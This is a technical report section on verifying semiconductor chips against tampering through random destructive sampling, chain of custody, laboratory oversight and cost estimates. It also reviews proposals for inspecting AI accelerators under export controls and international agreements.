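Random sampling gives every part the same chance of selection, but chips do not vary independently. Dies from one wafer share the same processing, wafers move through the foundry in batches, and finished parts travel in trays and shipments, so ten parts from the same tray may provide little more information than one. *Sampling considerations for semiconductor manufacture* (1994) discusses this nested structure and warns that improper sampling raises the risk of a wrong conclusion.

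The remedy is to divide the parts into groups, or strata, and choose some at random from each. Useful groups are:

- manufacturing lots, if the vendor will disclose them
- date codes on the packages
- supply routes, such as direct purchases, distributors and warranty replacements

Suppose a delivery consists of five equal lots, and every part in one lot has been altered. Five parts chosen at random from the whole delivery would miss that lot 33% of the time, while taking one part from each lot would always catch an altered part. If only some parts in the lot were altered, however, one unaltered sample would be weak evidence about the rest of the lot. A buyer with many lots and a small budget therefore has to choose between testing a few parts from every lot and testing more parts from fewer lots.

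Date codes can mislead because a counterfeiter can print the same code on parts of different origin. The buyer's records of what arrived, when, and from whom are more reliable. Warranty replacements deserve their own group because they arrive in small numbers, often for a known machine, which makes them convenient for an attacker with one target.

The parts to be destroyed should be chosen after delivery, when the supplier can no longer influence the choice. A supplier that knows which parts will go to the laboratory can make sure those are good, and parts that a vendor sends specifically for analysis are useful only as references. Someone on the buyer's side could also influence the choice. NSA suggests automated random selection, or having several independent parties choose the parts and then confirm that the same parts reach the laboratory.

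A practical procedure is to list every serial number in the delivery, lock the list and then draw the sample from it in front of witnesses. The list should include parts already installed in machines. If the buyer excludes them because they are inconvenient to remove, the result applies only to the spares.

### Keeping track of each part

Random selection is useless if someone can swap the chosen parts before inspection. The NSA recommends that buyers record every arrival, removal and handling of a part under its unique identifier. Packages should be shipped with numbered seals, and the shipping documents should list the seal numbers. Parts awaiting inspection should be locked up. The parts that stay in use need similar care, because a clean sample provides no evidence about a part that someone swaps in later.

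A serial number on a label is poor proof of identity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly helped smuggle servers to China and set up non-working replicas for inspectors, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. The case concerns where the servers were, not whether their circuits were intact, but someone could use the same trick to give a laboratory a harmless chip to test.

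An electronic identifier is harder to copy. In the scheme NSA describes, the chip holds a private key that nobody can read out. The buyer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it, and the buyer checks the signature against a public key from the vendor, not the distributor. For field programmable gate arrays without such a key, the buyer can temporarily load a circuit that derives an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences. The buyer records the identifier with the serial number and erases the circuit. Loading the circuit again later shows whether the part is the same one. An accelerator's logic is fixed, so its buyer can't load such a circuit and depends on whatever identifier the vendor built in.

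The link breaks when the laboratory opens the package, because a dead chip cannot sign anything. The laboratory can bridge the gap with a continuous record:

1. Check the electronic identifier and photograph the package markings immediately before opening.
2. Film the opening without a break, with an outside witness present.
3. Photograph the bare die at once, including its sawn edges, whose small chips and cracks differ from die to die.
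4. Take an overview image at each later stage that shows enough of the same edges to recognize the die.

If a package contains several dies, the laboratory has to label and track each one separately, because the signature comes from only one die and does not identify the others. The record also does not protect against a laboratory that fakes the entire record.

### Checking the laboratory's report

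NSA points out that a dishonest laboratory could throw the parts away and return photographs of a good one. It could also do the work properly and falsify the findings. NSA advises buyers to demand a detailed report and the return of the remains. The remains show that someone took the right number of parts apart, but full delayering leaves little of each circuit to check.

NSA also says a buyer should choose at least one of three stronger options. The buyer can add known bad parts to the sample without telling the laboratory, use a second laboratory or an expert observer, or do the inspection itself with two people checking each other. NSA concedes that these steps make false reports harder but do not rule them out.

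Hiding bad parts in the sample works well against carelessness. A laboratory that skips half the parts at random will miss both of two planted parts a quarter of the time, but all of five only about 3% of the time. The planted defects have to resemble the alteration the buyer fears, because detecting a part with the wrong die shows only that the laboratory opened the package. Testing cell-by-cell comparison this way would require manufacturing a chip with a few altered cells, so it is far cheaper to alter the laboratory's copy of the layout instead.

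### A public protocol for destructive sampling

The problem becomes harder when many people rely on the same chips and do not trust one another. Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, considers this case for chips with trusted execution environments. The operator cannot convince outsiders by testing some of its own chips, because it might be colluding with the manufacturer.

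The participants did not arrive at a finished protocol, but they outlined its steps:

1. The manufacturer registers every chip in a batch on a public blockchain, a shared record that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. It may include some deliberately altered chips. In that case it also publishes a commitment, a sealed cryptographic record of which ones they are.
3. A public source of random numbers selects the chips for destructive analysis. Whistleblowers can nominate others if they put down a deposit.
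4. The verifiers publish their results, and the manufacturer reveals the list of altered chips.
5. The same random source assigns the remaining chips to buyers.

Registering the chips before the draw prevents the manufacturer from removing suspicious ones once it knows the selection. Public randomness lets outsiders confirm that nobody manipulated the selection. Committing to the list of deliberate alterations in advance stops the manufacturer from adding a chip to it after a verifier finds a problem.

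The notes leave two conflicts unsettled, and nobody can repeat the analysis because it destroys the chip. If a verifier passes a chip that the manufacturer listed as altered, the verifier may have been careless or the manufacturer may never have altered it. If a verifier reports a Trojan in an unlisted chip, it may have found a real attack or may be lying to damage the manufacturer.

Stopping the analysis halfway and keeping the remains as evidence would help only if the chip could still be identified from them. The participants suggest watermarking the hardware or carrying out the analysis in public, as is done with some vote recounts. A dispute over a change in the masks is easier to settle, because a second verifier can look at the same position on another chip. That check isn't available when the accusation is about a single swapped part.

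Flashbots' later protocol in *ZTEE* assumes that inspection leaves the chip intact, which removes much of the difficulty. A second verifier checks every reported failure, and a random selection of passed chips is inspected again. Both proposals assign chips to buyers at random, which also makes a destructive sample much more informative.

Suppose an attacker wants at least one altered chip to reach a customer who buys 100 chips from a batch of 10,000. If the attacker knows which chips the customer will receive, altering one is enough, and a sample of ten has a 0.1% chance of including it. If the chips are assigned at random, the attacker has to alter nearly 300 to have a 95% chance of success, and a sample of ten would then include an altered chip about 26% of the time. The random assignment must happen after the attacker's last chance to tamper with the parts, because someone who intercepts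 the delivery truck already knows which customer will receive them.

Flashbots also hopes to express the result as a statement about incentives: an attack does not pay unless its reward exceeds a certain amount. In a simple version, the attacker gains R by succeeding and loses C if caught, and p is the probability of being caught. The attack pays on average if:

(1 − p) × R > p × C

If one part in 10,000 is altered and the laboratory samples ten, the probability of detection is 0.001, so the loss from being caught would have to be 999 times the gain to deter the attacker. If the change is in the masks and the laboratory detects it 90% of the time, a loss of more than one ninth of the gain is enough. Deterrence therefore works best when a single analysis is already informative. It also depends on discovery leading to punishment, which is doubtful if nobody can prove who made the change.

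### Looking for a single swapped part

A buyer who fears that an attacker has targeted a single part is better off screening the whole delivery first. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes measuring the power consumption of incoming parts and reserving forensic analysis for the few that look unusual. The method needs neither the manufacturer's cooperation nor a trusted chip, and it leaves the parts usable.

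Suppose the screening singles out 100 of 10,000 parts, and the altered part has a 30% chance of being among them. Destroying ten of the 100 gives a 3% chance of examining the altered part, 30 times better than a random sample of ten from the whole lot. If the alteration does not affect power consumption, as is likely for a few exchanged cells, the chance falls to 0.1%, the same as for a random sample, and the screening only took some testing time.

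If the laboratory records each part's electrical behavior before destroying it and then finds the circuit intact, those measurements can serve as a reference for screening the parts still in use.

Parts chosen because they look suspicious are not a random sample, so the buyer cannot use them in the formulas for the upper bound. A sensible buyer spends some of the budget on suspicious parts and some on randomly chosen ones, and reports the two groups separately.

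If the laboratory confirms that one part in a random sample of ten is altered, the share of altered parts in the whole lot could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and the buyer should take the lot out of service. The laboratory now knows where to look, so it can expose and photograph a single small area on each further part, which makes much larger samples practical.

### Proposals for verifying AI chips

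Several proposals for checking AI chips under export controls or international agreements include random samples, but few say that inspectors should destroy the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists delayering, scanning and verifying the circuits of a random sample of chips as one option for securing the hardware, possibly combined with oversight of manufacturing. It describes these steps as technically ambitious. Inspectors could get results sooner by examining several chips at the same time, using many electron beams, or taking a separate copy of the chip down to each layer and scanning all the layers at once. According to the report, this would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

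Examining each layer on a different chip works for detecting a change in the masks, which affects every chip, but is risky for less widespread alterations. Suppose inspectors examine 20 layers, each on a different chip, and half of all chips have the same alteration, confined to one layer. The inspectors would miss it half the time, because they look at that layer on only one chip. Examining every layer of all 20 chips would almost certainly reveal it.

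Other proposals are less specific. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors evaluate chip designs and confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" implement them, but it does not name an inspection technique for this measure. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a small processor that would monitor how an AI accelerator is used. One of their options for making the processor trustworthy is to publish its design and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. They do not say whether scanning would destroy the chips or how many chips would need to be scanned. They also suggest running the same instructions on processors from three manufacturers and using the majority result, which would limit the harm from one altered supply chain without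 requiring chip inspections.

Avellar and Grunewald propose drawing random serial numbers and asking the owners to return those chips at short notice, to show that the chips are still where they should be. The owners get them back afterward. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a registry that would follow each advanced AI chip from fabrication to destruction. Neither measure checks a circuit, but a registry would give inspectors the complete list they need for a fair draw, since chips missing from the list could never be selected.

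Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives sufficient protection. They recommend stricter checks for the most critical chips and neutral third parties to carry them out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites this conclusion as a reason not to depend on proving that a particular chip is unaltered. It describes a monitoring system for AI clusters that does not require both sides to trust the same processor.

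The number of chips inspectors would have to destroy depends on the violation they are looking for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. If a state with 100,000 chips needed 5,000 altered ones to hide such a project, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. A data-center operator worried about espionage faces a harder problem, because one altered switch chip in the right place might be enough for a spy.

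## Cost, turnaround and commissioning the work

Examining a part costs between a few hundred dollars, for identifying a die, and several million, for comparing one layer of an accelerator's main die with its layout. University laboratories publish hourly rates for microscopes and staff, but the price lists cited here give no price for comparing a circuit with its layout. The totals for that work are therefore estimates based on hourly rates, assumed working hours and the false-alarm rate of the 28 nm experiment.

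### What laboratories charge

Several US universities rent their instruments to companies. The rates below come from Virginia Tech NCFL's *Instrument Rates* (2025), Utah Nanofab's *Electron Microscopy & Surface Analysis Lab Rates* (2025), NC State AIF's *Pricing* (2026) and Clemson University's *Billing Rates* for the 2026–27 financial year. FIB stands for focused ion beam.

| Hourly rate for companies | SEM | FIB | Staff |
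|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Virginia Tech NCFL | $91 | $102 | $92 |
| Utah Nanofab, from April 2026 | Not quoted here | $144 by day, $72 overnight | Not quoted here |
| NC State AIF | $158 | $263 | $184 |
| Clemson University | $175 | $175 | $60 |

A long scan needs little supervision, so it can run overnight at a discount. Utah's dual-beam FIB instrument includes an SEM. At its overnight rate, 200 hours of scanning would cost $14,400, less than half the price of the same time on NC State's SEM.

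Commercial laboratories also have to cover legal review, confidentiality measures and profit, so a buyer should treat estimates based on university rates as a lower limit.

### Levels of service

The labor and prices in this table are estimates, and the prices exclude the destroyed parts. The low prices are based on Virginia Tech's rates and the high prices on NC State's.

| Service | Parts destroyed | Main equipment | Skilled labor | Elapsed time | Price |
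|---|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| Die identification | 1–3 | X-ray, acid or mill, light microscope | 2–8 hours | 3 days to 2 weeks | $200–1,600 |
| Process cross-section | 1–2 | FIB, SEM, TEM | 20–28 hours | 1–4 weeks | $3,400–8,300 |
| Selected regions of an accelerator | 1–4 | Precision thinning, FIB, SEM | 470–1,020 hours | 3–6 months | $66,000–268,000 |
| Whole die of a small support chip | 2–8 | Precision thinning, SEM | 280–490 hours | 2–3 months | $45,000–131,000 |
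| Whole main die of an accelerator, one layer | 4 or more | Full-die thinning, SEM, preferably with many beams | 25,000 hours | A year or more | $3–6 million, plus preparation |

Some providers publish fees and turnaround times for die identification. The *Equipment List* (2024) of the HKUST SPADE Center, a Hong Kong university laboratory, gives HK$160 to HK$920 (about $20 to $120) for opening a package by hand. In *Counterfeit Mitigation*, the test company Micross advertises individual tests in as little as three days and full-lot testing under AS6171 in as little as two weeks. Dirty PCBs, a small vendor in Shenzhen, promises a die photograph in 5 to 10 days. It says the picture is clear enough to verify a chip's identity but not to distinguish individual gates.

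The cheapest services do not suit every part. HKUST says it cannot manually open ball grid array packages, which have solder balls across the underside and are common for processors. It also limits its wet-etch delayering, at HK$150 to HK$320 per layer, to chips with two metal layers. An accelerator would need a laboratory that can mechanically remove the lid and heat-spreading material, which costs more than the table's range for identification.

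The estimate for a cross-section allows eight hours on a FIB and four on a TEM, both with an operator, and one or two days to interpret the measurements. The *Price List for Property Analysis / Packaging* (2024) from ETRI, a South Korean research institute, lists 240,000 won for a simple cross-section sample of silicon and another 107,000 won, or 45% more, for targeting a specific area. A low price is of little use if the laboratory has no measurements from known processes to compare with the result.

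Comparing a whole accelerator die is expensive, even for the cell layer alone. Scanning an 800 square millimeter die with one beam would take 370 days and cost $0.8 to $1.4 million. If logic fills half the die and its cells are a tenth the size of 28 nm cells, the false-alarm rate measured at 28 nm would produce about 1.5 million false alarms. Checking them at one minute each would take about 25,000 hours and cost $2.3 to $4.6 million. A multi-beam microscope would shorten the scan but not the checking, so better comparison software could save more money.

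### A budget for a support chip and one for an accelerator

Suppose a data-center operator wants to check the 50-square-millimeter die of a server management controller, and a few security circuits covering four square millimeters of an accelerator's compute die. In both cases, the vendor supplies the layout, and the laboratory works from the back of the die and compares only the cells with that layout. It scans one die completely and uses a second to check unexplained flags.

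The budgets assume that the controller costs $30 and the accelerator costs $50,000. The operator should replace these figures with the prices it pays. The budgets also assume that logic fills half of the controller's die, at 28 nm density, and all of the chosen accelerator regions, at ten times that density.

| | Support chip, first | Support chip, repeat | Accelerator, first | Accelerator, repeat |
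|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parts destroyed | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Staff hours: cross-section, recipe and preparation | 168 | 40 | 524 | 120 |
| Staff hours: running the scan | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Staff hours: software and detection test | 120 | 30 | 200 | 50 |
| Staff hours: checking flags | 156 | 156 | 250 | 250 |
| SEM hours | 240 | 210 | 300 | 220 |
| FIB and TEM hours | 8 | 0 | 124 | 30 |
| Laboratory cost | $68,000–131,000 | $45,000–84,000 | $135,000–268,000 | $66,000–129,000 |
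| Cost of destroyed parts | $240 | $60 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $68,000–131,000 | $45,000–84,000 | $335,000–468,000 | $116,000–179,000 |

The laboratory bills for the two chips are similar, and each budget includes 200 hours for the main scan and follow-up images. That is enough time to image the controller's whole die at 10 nm per pixel, but only 0.5% of the accelerator's compute die, which needs 5 nm pixels and a longer dwell time.

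The first analysis of a chip model costs more because the laboratory has to develop its preparation recipe and set the software's threshold. Repeating the analysis on another chip of the same model avoids most of this work, which for an accelerator saves $68,000 to $139,000 in laboratory costs alone. An operator that moves to another laboratory will have to pay for much of this work again, so the contract should entitle it to a written copy of the recipe.

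The operator can also save money by using accelerators that have failed in service for the cross-section and practice, because a failed unit of the same model has the same layers. This work takes three of the four accelerators in the first analysis, so using failed units would save up to $150,000, provided the warranty does not require the operator to return them. The fourth has to come from the sample under examination. If the accelerator's two compute dies are identical, as assumed in the repeat budget, one package supplies both the die to scan and the die for checking flags.

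Examining ten accelerators would cost $1.4 to $2.1 million, including $650,000 for 13 destroyed units. Even if all ten were clean, a quarter of the delivery could still be altered, as the sampling calculations showed. The expense is easier to justify if the operator fears a change in the masks, because examining one or two parts may then be enough.

Checking the wiring as well would raise the cost sharply. At the error rate that Gehrmann and colleagues measured on familiar chips, every million metal lines would add about 7,200 differences, which would take about 120 hours to check. The laboratory would also have to prepare and scan each wiring layer.

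Steffen Becker, who worked on the four-chip experiment, told COMPAMED that the method is worthwhile only if there is already a concrete suspicion. That is sensible advice for most chips at these prices. A large operator might still examine one management controller per mask revision without any suspicion, because $45,000 to $131,000 is small compared with the cost of the servers that depend on the controller.

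### Turnaround and payment in stages

At 40 hours a week, one person would need about 12 weeks for the first support-chip analysis and about 26 for the accelerator. More staff can share the checking, but preparation and scanning must be done in order. The laboratory may also have a queue. HKUST, for example, charges one and a half times its basic rate to move a job ahead of others, and double on Sundays and public holidays.

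The operator can limit its losses by paying in stages:

1. The laboratory makes the cross-section and prepares a practice die.
2. It scans a small test area and searches for known changes in a copy of the layout.
3. It prepares and scans the suspect die.
4. It checks the flags and writes the report.

If the second stage shows that the images are too poor to distinguish the cells, the operator can stop before the laboratory opens a suspect part. The contract should specify the detection rate required at this stage and who bears the cost if the laboratory ruins a sample.

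### Buying the equipment

*Failure Analysis (FA) Equipment*, an undated guide to failure-analysis tools, gives rough purchase prices of $20,000 to $30,000 for an automatic decapsulation system, $40,000 to $60,000 for a reactive ion etcher, $300,000 to $400,000 for an SEM and $500,000 to $700,000 for a FIB. Together these cost about $0.9 to $1.2 million.

Current equipment for advanced chips may cost much more. Becker calls a better SEM a multi-million-dollar investment, and Karadağ and colleagues say the same of preparation and imaging equipment. Buying such equipment makes sense only for an organization that expects to examine chips regularly and can keep specialists employed. Even at the guide's prices, an SEM costs as much as the microscope time for about ten repeat analyses at NC State's rate.

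### Who can do the work, and what they stand to gain

**Chip makers and foundries** have the failure-analysis laboratories that are technically best placed to do the work, because they know the layer thicknesses, have the cell library and can practice on rejected dies. A chip designer wants to catch a foundry that altered its product, but may keep the discovery quiet to avoid recalls and lawsuits. A foundry's laboratory has a more direct conflict of interest if the foundry is under suspicion. A buyer that uses either should have its own observer present and keep some parts for an independent check.

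Becker suggests that the design house hire a specialized analysis company and give it the chips and the necessary parts of the layout. The analysis is then done by a separate company, but the design house still chooses the chips and pays for the work. The buyer should therefore choose the chips and receive the report directly from the analysis company.

Test laboratories such as Micross mainly check for counterfeits. Accreditation gives the buyer some assurance about their procedures, but accreditation for counterfeit tests does not show that a laboratory can compare a circuit with its layout. Micross describes itself as independent of the source of supply, which matters because a distributor that tests its own stock earns money when the lot passes. AERI, a distributor, wrote in a 2013 blog post, *Counterfeit Parts*, that in-depth testing cost more than $400 per lot and that some customers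 chose only the free tests.

Commercial teardown firms have the most visible experience with current accelerators. In April 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced early findings from its teardown of NVIDIA's B200 platform. It identified SK hynix as the memory supplier and the packaging technology as TSMC's, but this work did not check the platform's integrity.

SemiAnalysis announced a competing laboratory, STEEL, in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports that SemiAnalysis spent 18 months building it in Hillsboro, Oregon. Its equipment includes plasma FIB, SEM, TEM and X-ray tomography, according to DAC's *Decoding from Token to Lithography* (2026), a conference program. The laboratory sells custom teardowns and has already earned revenue from data-center chips. These tools can prepare and image small regions, but SemiAnalysis has not published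 a detection rate for altered cells.

In the article that launched STEEL, Ahmad and Wagner write that TechInsights' private equity owners are selling the company and that it has invested too little in equipment. SemiAnalysis gains customers if buyers believe this. Tom's Hardware noted at the time that nobody had officially confirmed the sale. Oakley Capital, one of the owners, says it took a majority stake through a new fund in 2022, alongside management and funds run by CVC. Either way, a buyer can protect itself with a contract that requires the laboratory to return or delete confidential layouts and images if its ownership changes.

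Both firms also sell what they learn about chips. Oakley says 65% of TechInsights' revenue is recurring, after a move to subscriptions, and that its work helps customers prove the value of patents. A chip vendor may hesitate to give its layout to a firm whose other customers include competitors or patent owners looking for infringement. SemiAnalysis publishes some of its teardowns, including that of the Kirin 9030, so a customer that wants secrecy should require it in the contract. Dirty PCBs, a cheap service, also adds die images to an open database unless the customer arranges otherwise.

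**Government laboratories** may have the strongest capabilities, but private companies usually cannot simply hire them. They may also classify their findings, and an intelligence service that discovers a weakness could prefer to exploit it rather than disclose it. Karadağ and colleagues point out that when a government agency hires a contractor, it cannot independently verify the results if the tools and data are proprietary.

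**Universities** charge low hourly rates and have published the most useful detection tests, including the four-chip experiment. Researchers want to publish, so a buyer should agree in advance on what they may publish about the chip. Students who know the recipe may also graduate before a repeat analysis. Among the papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed, tools or data were published for 19% of those without defense or industry ties, 10% of those with defense ties and 7% of those with industry ties. A buyer can therefore inspect a university's methods more easily.

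### Legal limits

In the United States, the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 protects mask works, the patterns that form a chip's layers, against copying. Section 906 makes an exception for reverse engineering, which allows a person to reproduce a mask work solely to teach, analyze or evaluate the techniques in it, or its circuitry, logic flow or organization of components. This exception appears to cover photographing a chip and recovering its netlist to look for tampering, though it does not cover using the images to manufacture a copy.

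The exception covers only rights under that Act, so it is no defense to claims of patent infringement or breach of contract. A purchase agreement or software license may forbid reverse engineering, and an operator that leases its accelerators needs the owner's consent to destroy them. Opening a part normally voids its warranty. The best time to negotiate permission for destructive testing is before a large purchase, while the vendor still wants the order.

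A laboratory that receives the layout will have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should allow the laboratory to tell the buyer about every mismatch, including its position and the expected and observed cell types. Otherwise, the vendor could use confidentiality to suppress the result.

Export rules can apply to both the chip and information about it. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending a controlled accelerator to a foreign laboratory is an export even if the laboratory will destroy it, and may require a license. Sending controlled technical data abroad, or showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, can also require a license. Karadağ and colleagues warn that even open-source tools for reverse engineering chips could count as dual-use technology under European Union rules and need export approval. The buyer should settle these questions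 before choosing a laboratory, because getting a license could take longer than the analysis.

### What the report must contain

The order should name the standard the laboratory will follow, if one applies. For a counterfeit check, citing AS6171's decapsulation sheet in the contract also brings in the standard's general requirements, according to SAE. For a comparison with the layout, the buyer has to write most of the requirements itself. It should reject a report that omits any of the following:

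- **Part identity and custody.** The report gives each part's serial number and markings, explains how the buyer selected it, and lists everyone who held it. Photographs link the sealed package to the bare die.
- **Reference version.** It names the layout revision and gives the file's cryptographic hash, or identifies the trusted chip or second sample. It also lists any blocks or fill missing from the reference.
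- **Layers and area covered.** A map shows what the laboratory imaged on each layer, with damaged, dusty and blurred places marked as not inspected. The percentage of the die inspected should appear in the summary.
- **Image resolution.** The report gives the pixel size, dwell time, beam voltage and detector for each layer. It includes sample images of the smallest features.
- **Detection test on known changes.** It states how many changes somebody else hid in the layout copy, how many the laboratory found, and the false-alarm rate. It separates added cells from replaced ones and lists the cell types that the images cannot distinguish.
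- **Unresolved flags.** It lists every flag that the laboratory could not explain, with its coordinates and an image. It also gives the number of flags that inspectors dismissed, and their reasons.
- **Retained raw images.** The buyer receives the original tiles, their positions, and the software version and settings. In both budgets, the main scan of the cell layer produces less than one terabyte at one byte per pixel, so storage cost is no reason to discard it. Another laboratory can then repeat the comparison without destroying another chip.
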